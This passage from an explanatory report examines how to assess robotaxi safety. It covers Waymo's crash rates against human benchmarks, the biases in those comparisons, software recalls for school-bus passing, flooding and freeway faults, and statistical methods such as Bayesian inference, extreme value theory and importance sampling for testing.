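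Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only three such crashes, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

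The weakest point of the study is its judgement about which crashes people would report. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because it would include every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that people reported. Still, the result could be reversed if the judgement were badly wrong. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers should have counted 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out.

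Two checks suggest that they were not so far off. The first uses police involvement, which the federal reports noted in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, which would make its rate 59% lower than the human rate.

As a second check, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model apply written rules to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be 61% lower than the human rate. Jang also found that the model missed many crashes with police involvement because the operators' descriptions didn't mention it, so counts based on those descriptions are likely to be too low.

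### Why the city results differ

The IIHS results vary greatly between cities and don't match Waymo's. The table also gives the reductions in injury crashes calculated from the IIHS study's rates, with Waymo's number of crashes in brackets.

| City | IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower (31) | 81% lower (7) | 71% lower |
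| Los Angeles | 71% lower (6) | 77% lower (2) | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower (25) | 76% lower (5) | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (2) | 100% lower (0) | 84% lower |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had 2. Its true crash rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's own figure for Austin covers 21 million miles.

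The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within San Francisco, where people crash more often. The IIHS researchers also didn't reweight the benchmark by where Waymo drives. They put the human rate at 2.40 crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimated 5.86 for the county and 8.08 after reweighting. With Waymo's estimates, the same 25 crashes would put its crash rate 73% or 81% below that of human drivers.

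California's crash records are also incomplete. The state requires police to report injury crashes to its database, but not crashes that only damage property, and some agencies report few or none of those. In the IIHS data, 53% of San Francisco's human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Some of that gap probably comes from missing property-damage crashes, which would make San Francisco's drivers look safer than they are. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage instead of $1,000, may also add minor crashes to the Phoenix figure. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reductions in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco are all between 76% and 81%. Waymo (2025) says it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its data page in June 2025 because of the gaps in California, though it still offers the figures for download.

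In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS study's results are more favorable to Waymo than those on Waymo's own page. One reason is that Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers usually left out a crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Waymo's method therefore counts more injury crashes involving its own cars. It also adds unreported injury crashes to the human total.

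### Insurance claims

Researchers at Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to count third-party liability claims instead of using police reports. People make these claims when they hold another vehicle responsible for their injury or damage, so the claims provide some evidence of responsibility, which Waymo's crash counts don't.

In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

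The second study also tested whether Waymo has fewer claims only because its cars are newer. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

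Swiss Re matched human drivers to Waymo by the postcodes where policyholders live, which are only a rough guide to where they drive. The benchmark also included freeway driving, which probably made the comparison harder for Waymo. Most importantly, the studies aren't fully independent, because Waymo supplied its own mileage figures and some of its employees were co-authors.

### Drunk and distracted drivers

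Goodall's objection that the average human rate includes drunk and distracted driving applies to Waymo's benchmarks too. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls this standard far too low and points out that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in each city. Waymo does compare its software with an attentive driver in simulation.

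Comparing Waymo with careful drivers would shrink its advantage but not reverse it. If the benchmarks were lowered by a third, in line with Goodall's estimate for careful driving, the advantage would fall from 82% to 73% for injury crashes, and from 68% to 53% in the IIHS study.

The difference between careful and average drivers is probably larger for serious crashes, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Waymo's serious-injury rate is only 15% of the human benchmark. The data would still show that Waymo does better than careful drivers unless careful drivers had at least 85% fewer serious crashes than average.

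### Empty cars

Human-driven cars always have at least one person aboard, but robotaxis often drive empty between passengers. With fewer people involved, the same collision is less likely to hurt someone. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the Waymo had passengers.

Jang measured the effect in federal data on 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes in which the automated car had passengers and 14% of those in which it was empty, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Jang concludes that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes. If every automated car had carried passengers, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars did, injury crashes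 would have been 56% more common. Raising Waymo's injury rate by that much would reduce its advantage from 82% to 72%.

Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Its crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%, so empty seats can't account for most of the improvement. An empty car also puts fewer people at risk, although this benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

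Waymo says that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes increased.

A harsher test makes several of these corrections at once. If people reported every injury crash, the benchmark were a careful driver, and every Waymo carried passengers, Waymo would still have 38% fewer injury crashes. The reweighting raised the injury benchmarks by 19% to 38% in the three cities Chen and colleagues studied, and removing it as well would leave a reduction of roughly 20%. Each of these assumptions is unfavourable to Waymo, and people certainly don't report every injury crash, so the true reduction is probably much larger.

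### Remote staff

Waymo's crash record measures the software together with the remote staff who advise it. That doesn't make the comparison with human drivers unfair, since passengers and other road users are exposed to the whole service. But the record doesn't show how the software would do without them, and the crash rate might rise if each worker had to help many more cars.

The federal reporting form makes this harder to study because it doesn't distinguish between advising the car and controlling it directly. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of its driverless cars, although it uses remote assistance. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 covered 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, so a researcher who used only those reports to study the industry would be studying almost only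 Waymo.

### Figures the company supplies

Outside researchers have little choice but to use the mileage Waymo publishes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance prices, estimates mileage by interpolating between Waymo's announcements.

Overstated mileage could reverse the finding, but only if the error were very large. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, 64 crashes would occur in about 16 million miles, so Waymo would have to have reported three times the distance it actually drove. To reverse its current injury results, it would have to have reported more than five times the actual distance.

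Jang's work offers some evidence that doesn't depend on mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. We can't conclude from this that driverless cars crash less often overall, only that they rarely hit the vehicle in front in this kind of crash.

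Missing crash reports are a more realistic concern than false mileage. NHTSA can act against companies that don't report their crashes, as it did against Cruise for failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers use to judge severity, and nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study had some text blacked out.

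The lack of mileage figures is a bigger problem for the rest of the industry, because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month, place and type of operation, mark one main record for each crash, and ban companies from blacking out whole descriptions. They expect their own method, reading every report by hand, to take too long as fleets grow.

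Since federal rules changed in June 2025, companies no longer have to report most crashes that cause no injuries and $1,000 or less in damage. They still have to report such a crash if it involved only their vehicle or if their vehicle hit something. No data on human drivers are collected under the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a human benchmark. It doesn't expect the change to affect its results for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

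### Harms that aren't crashes

Crash rates exclude some of the harm robotaxis do. Streetsblog lists Waymos that blocked emergency vehicles, passed school buses and parked in bike lanes. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so if two other cars collide while avoiding a Waymo stopped in the road, the crash doesn't count. Police databases treat human-driven cars the same way, but the omission would favour Waymo if its cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

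These harms don't change the finding about crashes, but they could reduce the overall benefit. They would cancel it if they did about as much damage as the 55 serious-injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided over 271 million miles. A late ambulance can be fatal, so a few dozen bad delays might be enough. That many seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the federal crash data, which doesn't include delays.

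## Do old miles still count after the software or the roads change?

The mileage formulas assume that one system drives on one mix of roads for the whole test. But robotaxi companies keep updating the driving software, buying vehicles with new sensors and opening in cities with different weather, and any of these changes could make the cars more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors tend to either count all the earlier miles or discard them all.

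### Starting the count again

Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a collection of model safety arguments, test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. Waymo dated two of its driverless releases 20 August and 5 November 2025, eleven weeks apart, and may have issued others in between. It drives about 4 million miles a week, so a release collects about 16 million miles if it stays in use for four weeks and about 44 million if it stays in use for eleven.

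That is enough to compare a single release with human drivers on most kinds of crash. Showing a lower rate of serious-injury crashes takes 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks of driving. A release as safe as Waymo's past ones would have about an 85% chance of going that far without such a crash. But showing a lower death rate takes 272 million miles without a death, so Waymo would have to run the same release for 68 weeks.

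Counting each release separately also helps to catch one that is worse than the last. At Waymo's average rate, its cars would have about 11 injury crashes in the 16 million miles they drive in four weeks. If a new release doubled the rate, they would have about 21. An engineer who raised the alarm at 17 injury crashes would have an 86% chance of catching the change within four weeks, and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Comparing the cars only with human drivers would miss the problem, because the doubled rate would still be 64% below the human benchmark. Serious crashes are too rare for this check. Even if cars running a new release had them at ten times the previous rate, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none in four weeks.

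### Counting every mile

Waymo's headline comparison uses all of its driverless miles, whichever software release the cars were running. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles already dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It also points out that safety researchers routinely group different products. IIHS, for example, has studied automatic emergency braking by combining several manufacturers' systems. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, using internal tests before the release goes out.

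This is a reasonable way to measure how much good the service has done so far, but a poor way to find out whether the current software is safe. If Waymo had installed a release in July that caused as many serious crashes as human drivers do, it would have added three or four serious crashes in four weeks to the three already on record. The overall reduction would have fallen only from 95% to about 90%.

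Subtracting one of Waymo's published totals from the next shows roughly how its cars performed in a single quarter. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, they drove 51 million miles and had about 28 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 162. That is a reduction of between 80% and 85%, allowing for rounding, so the overall average did not obscure a decline in safety that spring. But a quarter may cover several software releases, and these figures stop at the end of June.

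Another option is to extrapolate the trend with reliability growth models, which engineers have long used to estimate from past failures and repairs how long a program will run before it fails again. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight of these models to 51 months of Waymo's supervised testing in California, during which the software or the safety driver had ended automated driving 528 times. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next such event. They recommend these forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. If the latest update had made the car far more dangerous, the models would still predict improvement until the next failure.

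### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues propose reducing the number of test miles needed by taking into account what engineers know before the road test begins. A Bayesian calculation starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Usually, the assessor has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a target failure rate and how confident they are that the car already meets it. The method makes the least favourable assumption about everything else.

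In their example, the target is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable assumption is that the car either only just meets the target or is only just worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds slightly towards the good car, so the distance needed is

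n = ln(odds needed / odds at the start) / (p − ε)

where p is the human death rate and ε is the target rate. With p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the others.

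| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough, so the road test adds nothing.

If the starting belief is wrong, the shorter test gives little protection against approving an unsafe car. A car slightly more deadly than human drivers has about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone. If the evidence at the start justified only 10% confidence that the car was safe, that clean record would raise the justified confidence to 19%, but the assessor would believe it was 95%.

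Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It could also draw on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. But they admit that nobody has yet shown how to justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

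The method also requires many more miles after a death. The method assumes that no car can do better than one death in a million billion miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a good car would be almost that safe. Such a car would practically never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car being tested is a bad one. With the same 90% starting belief, the theorem gives 1.6 billion miles for a test with one death, compared with 435 million for the ordinary test, and 3 billion for a test with two deaths. The method therefore doesn't reduce the miles Waymo needs, since its cars had been in crashes that killed two people by June 2026.

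The records also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. They find that if the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still be far too optimistic.

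### Carrying miles over to a new version

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to a car that changes. The assessor now also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, the new version needs 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

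The last figure is higher than what the old version needed when it started with no test miles. The assessor had good reason to think that the old version met the target, but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse.

Waymo currently takes nearly five weeks to drive 19 million miles, so even a 1% doubt about each release would use up much of that release's time on the road. A doubt that small would also be hard to justify. The doubt is about whether the death rate has risen, and no single release drives far enough to measure that rate, so a company can't check how often its past releases were no worse. Zhao and colleagues add that updating the main software changes which mistakes the backup system has to catch, so confidence in the backup may not carry over either.

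### A release that passed school buses

Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 shows how an update can make a car worse. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo describes this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

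Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. In one, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

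Waymo said it believed that its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's schools reported five more incidents in November after Waymo told them about the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The cause seems to have been different from the one Waymo had fixed, since this time the car remained stopped until the worker gave the wrong answer.

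On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Incidents per mile could still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty behaviour went on for only about eight weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year had passed since. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so the change can't be calculated. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

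None of this would have shown up in Waymo's crash statistics. Its cars drove roughly 25 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025 without hitting a child. A fault like this could persist for a long time without injuring anyone and then cause a terrible injury.

### New cities, weather and freeways

Old miles have carried over best to new cities with similar streets and weather. Waymo first included Atlanta in its comparison in June 2026, after 5.4 million miles there. It reported 86% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, close to the 82% for all five areas combined. Assuming that the earlier record would hold in Atlanta would have been about right.

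None of the five areas gets much snow, so Waymo's 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked through an easier case, in which a car moves from winter to summer in the same city. They assumed that difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, and that the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under those assumptions, a thousand winter situations without a failure counted as about 120 summer ones. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city couldn't claim even that much, because it would have no reason to believe the new conditions were at least as safe.

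Heavy rain exposed a fault that Waymo's cars had probably had for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. The recall that followed covers 3,791 vehicles and every version of the software since March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, mostly in Phoenix and California. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

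Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways, which it leaves out of its comparison with human drivers. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo then restricted freeway driving there. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day it stopped using freeways everywhere, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

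In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. A second recall for much the same error within six months suggests that the June fix missed some of the ways road crews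 close freeways.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | New software | More incidents; NHTSA is investigating the fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when they drive, with a final fix to follow | Waymo suspended service in four cities |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | No freeways at first, then new software | A second recall in November |
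| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeways; final fix still in development | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for police hand signals | New software, reportedly already installed | Too early to tell |

The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, so the two in November bring the total to at least eight.

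It is also unclear whether old miles still count when the vehicle changes. The flood recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so at least one weakness carried over. The strengths may have carried over too, but Waymo breaks down its published mileage by place, not by vehicle generation, so outsiders can't tell how far each generation has driven. If the sixth generation is worse, the combined figures would not show it for some time because they include the fifth generation's long record.

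### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closed ramp, the others probably will too, whereas after one human driver misreads it, the next usually reads it correctly. In the recall reports for school buses and floods, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. Its 13 freeway incidents in April and May fell on three dates, with 12 of them on just two. Independent mistakes would have been spread over many more days. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 similarly left robotaxis stopped in traffic across the city.

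Clustering like this increases the miles a test needs. If each dangerous fault killed five people before the company could stop the cars, the death rate would be five times the fault rate. Driving without a death puts an upper limit on the fault rate, and that limit falls as the miles add up. To show a death rate below the human one, the fleet would therefore have to drive five times as far without a death, or about 1.4 billion miles instead of 275 million.

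Waymo's crashes so far are probably closer to independent of one another, because many began with another driver's mistake. Its past record is therefore better evidence than this example might suggest, but it can't rule out a future release with a fault that affects every car at once.

The size of the fleet determines how much harm such a release could do before anyone noticed. If the release were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would kill someone about every two weeks at Waymo's current mileage. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, and at that size the same release would kill about two people a week.

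One precaution is to put new software into a few cars first and extend it to more as those cars drive safely. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes calculating how large each step can be while keeping the risk acceptable. Gradual release works best for faults that show up often. Waymo's school-bus release took about a month to reach most of the fleet, and the first incident Waymo knows of came about a week later.

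Shared software also lets a company correct driving errors much faster than it could with human drivers. Waymo updated every affected car within 12 days in the school-bus case. It imposed its first flood restrictions on the whole fleet on the day of the incident.

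## Can near misses, simulation and staged tests replace most of the miles?

Waymo would have to keep one software release on the road for more than a year to test its death rate, so developers look for evidence that accumulates faster. They count events that are more common than crashes, create dangerous situations on a closed track or in simulation, and replay old crashes with their own software driving. These methods find faults with far fewer road miles, but they are less useful for measuring failure rates and haven't yet established the death rate of any driverless car.

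### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when the software or the human supervisor ends automated driving during a test. For years, California required companies that tested with safety drivers to report their disengagements, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles. Baidu therefore ranked ahead of Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement compared with 13,219.

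The ranking meant very little. At Waymo's rate, Baidu would have had about eight disengagements on average over the distance it drove, with a 29% chance of six or fewer. The companies also drove on different roads, and each decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by choosing easier streets, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the test more dangerous.

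Disengagements are also a poor guide to how many crashes the safety drivers prevented. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* reports one crash per 42,017 miles of testing from September 2014 to March 2017. Goodall counted one takeover every 23 miles in California over a slightly longer period, or roughly 1,800 takeovers for each crash. Without supervision, the cars would have crashed twice as often if one takeover in 1,800 prevented a crash, and about 100 times as often if one in 18 did.

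Engineers can simulate what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for every takeover in Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations predicted another 29, so counting only the real contacts would have missed more than 60% of the total.

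### Hard braking and time to collision

Hard braking is cheap to record because it takes only an accelerometer. But the count includes correct emergency stops, such as braking for a child, and misses collisions in which the car never braked. A developer who tries to reduce the count may also make the car less safe, as Uber did by adding a braking delay to the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

Time to collision measures danger more directly. It is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

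time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction. For a car 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster, it is four seconds. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, classes an encounter as a near-crash if the time to collision falls to half a second or less, and as risk-free if it stays above two seconds. The measure misses some dangerous situations. Two cars travelling a metre apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, although they will crash if the one in front brakes. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

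### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the frequency of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates, by treating a crash as a near miss in which the time to collision fell to zero.

The tester chooses a threshold, such as one second, and records how far below it each close encounter falls. If the threshold is extreme enough, these shortfalls usually follow a known curve, the generalised Pareto distribution:

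P(shortfall greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ determines how quickly large shortfalls become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles without a crash, but in 2,000 encounters the time to collision drops below one second, by an average of 0.1 seconds. In a crash, it drops the full second to zero. If ξ is zero, the chance that one of these encounters ends in a crash is e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. Multiplying by 2,000 gives 0.09 crashes per million miles, or one every 11 million miles. Measuring that rate to within 20% by counting crashes would take about a billion miles of driving.

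The saving is enormous, but the result is very sensitive to ξ. With 2,000 encounters, the tester can estimate ξ only to within about ±0.04. The table shows how much the result changes over that range if the average shortfall stays at 0.1 seconds.

| ξ | Chance that a close encounter ends in a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 1 in 187,000 | 93 million |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 11 million |
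| 0.04 | 1 in 6,000 | 3 million |

Ten million miles of driving would narrow the estimate to between 7 million and 20 million miles per crash, which would be good enough for many purposes. But the estimate assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses, and if that assumption is wrong, recording more near misses can't correct the error.

Some kinds of crash produce no near misses, so counting near misses doesn't reveal the risk of them. Suppose the car in the example leaves plenty of room for every cyclist it detects, but once every 2 million miles fails to detect one and hits them at full speed. Its near misses would still imply one crash every 11 million miles, but it would actually crash once every 1.7 million. Near misses are therefore better evidence about errors of timing and distance than about failures of perception. Li, Sifakis and colleagues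 (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, similarly warn that a risk inferred from such measures is very different from a failure that testers have observed.

### Making danger more common

In a simulator, testers can create as many dangerous situations as they like instead of waiting for them to occur. A car that crashes in 1% of these situations doesn't have a 1% crash rate on the road, but importance sampling can convert the simulated rate into a road rate.

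Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The true crash rate is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all situations. If the simulator produces situation x with a different probability, q(x), we can multiply and divide by q(x) without changing the total:

crash rate = Σ P(x)c(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

The tester therefore draws situations from q and weights each crash by P(x)/q(x). If the simulator makes a situation 1,000 times more common than it is in real traffic, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

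For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 1% of these sharp cut-ins and at no other time. Its true crash rate is one per million encounters. A simulator that copied real traffic would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the tester makes half of the encounters sharp cut-ins, 20,000 encounters include 10,000 sharp cut-ins and produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one per million, from 5,000 times fewer encounters.

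The method works badly if the car also fails in situations the test doesn't focus on. Suppose the same car also crashes in one in a million ordinary encounters, which doubles its true rate to two per million. The accelerated test includes only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so it has a 99% chance of missing this fault and producing an estimate of half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, a crash occurs in an ordinary encounter and, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to around 100 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but almost every test gives the wrong answer.

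Long, crowded scenes cause a related problem, because a scene's weight is the product of the weights for every choice the tester altered. If a tester makes each of 20 choices either twice or half as likely, the weights could range from about a millionth to a million, and a few runs would dominate the result. Liu and Feng (2024) say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that many methods therefore handle only short segments with a few moving objects.

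### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature), trained a neural network to control the simulated vehicles around the car under test. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trying actions and scoring the results. The network learns from data on ordinary human driving which manoeuvres are likely to expose a weakness and when to make them. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for how rare those manoeuvres are in real traffic.

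Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because nearly all driving is uneventful. The researchers removed the moments when nothing dangerous could happen and joined the rest, so the network trained only on dense, informative data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the moments they kept.

Liu and Feng explain mathematically why this helps. A network learns by averaging the adjustments computed from many samples. The adjustments from uneventful samples roughly cancel out but still add noise. If a share s of the samples is safety-critical, keeping the others in multiplies the variance of the average by at least 1/s, assuming that the size of an adjustment doesn't depend on whether its sample is critical. With one critical sample in a million, the variance grows at least a millionfold.

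They call this the curse of rarity, and argue that it matters more than whether the distribution of rare events has a long tail. Standard methods for unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also grows as cars improve, because a safer car provides fewer failures to learn from.

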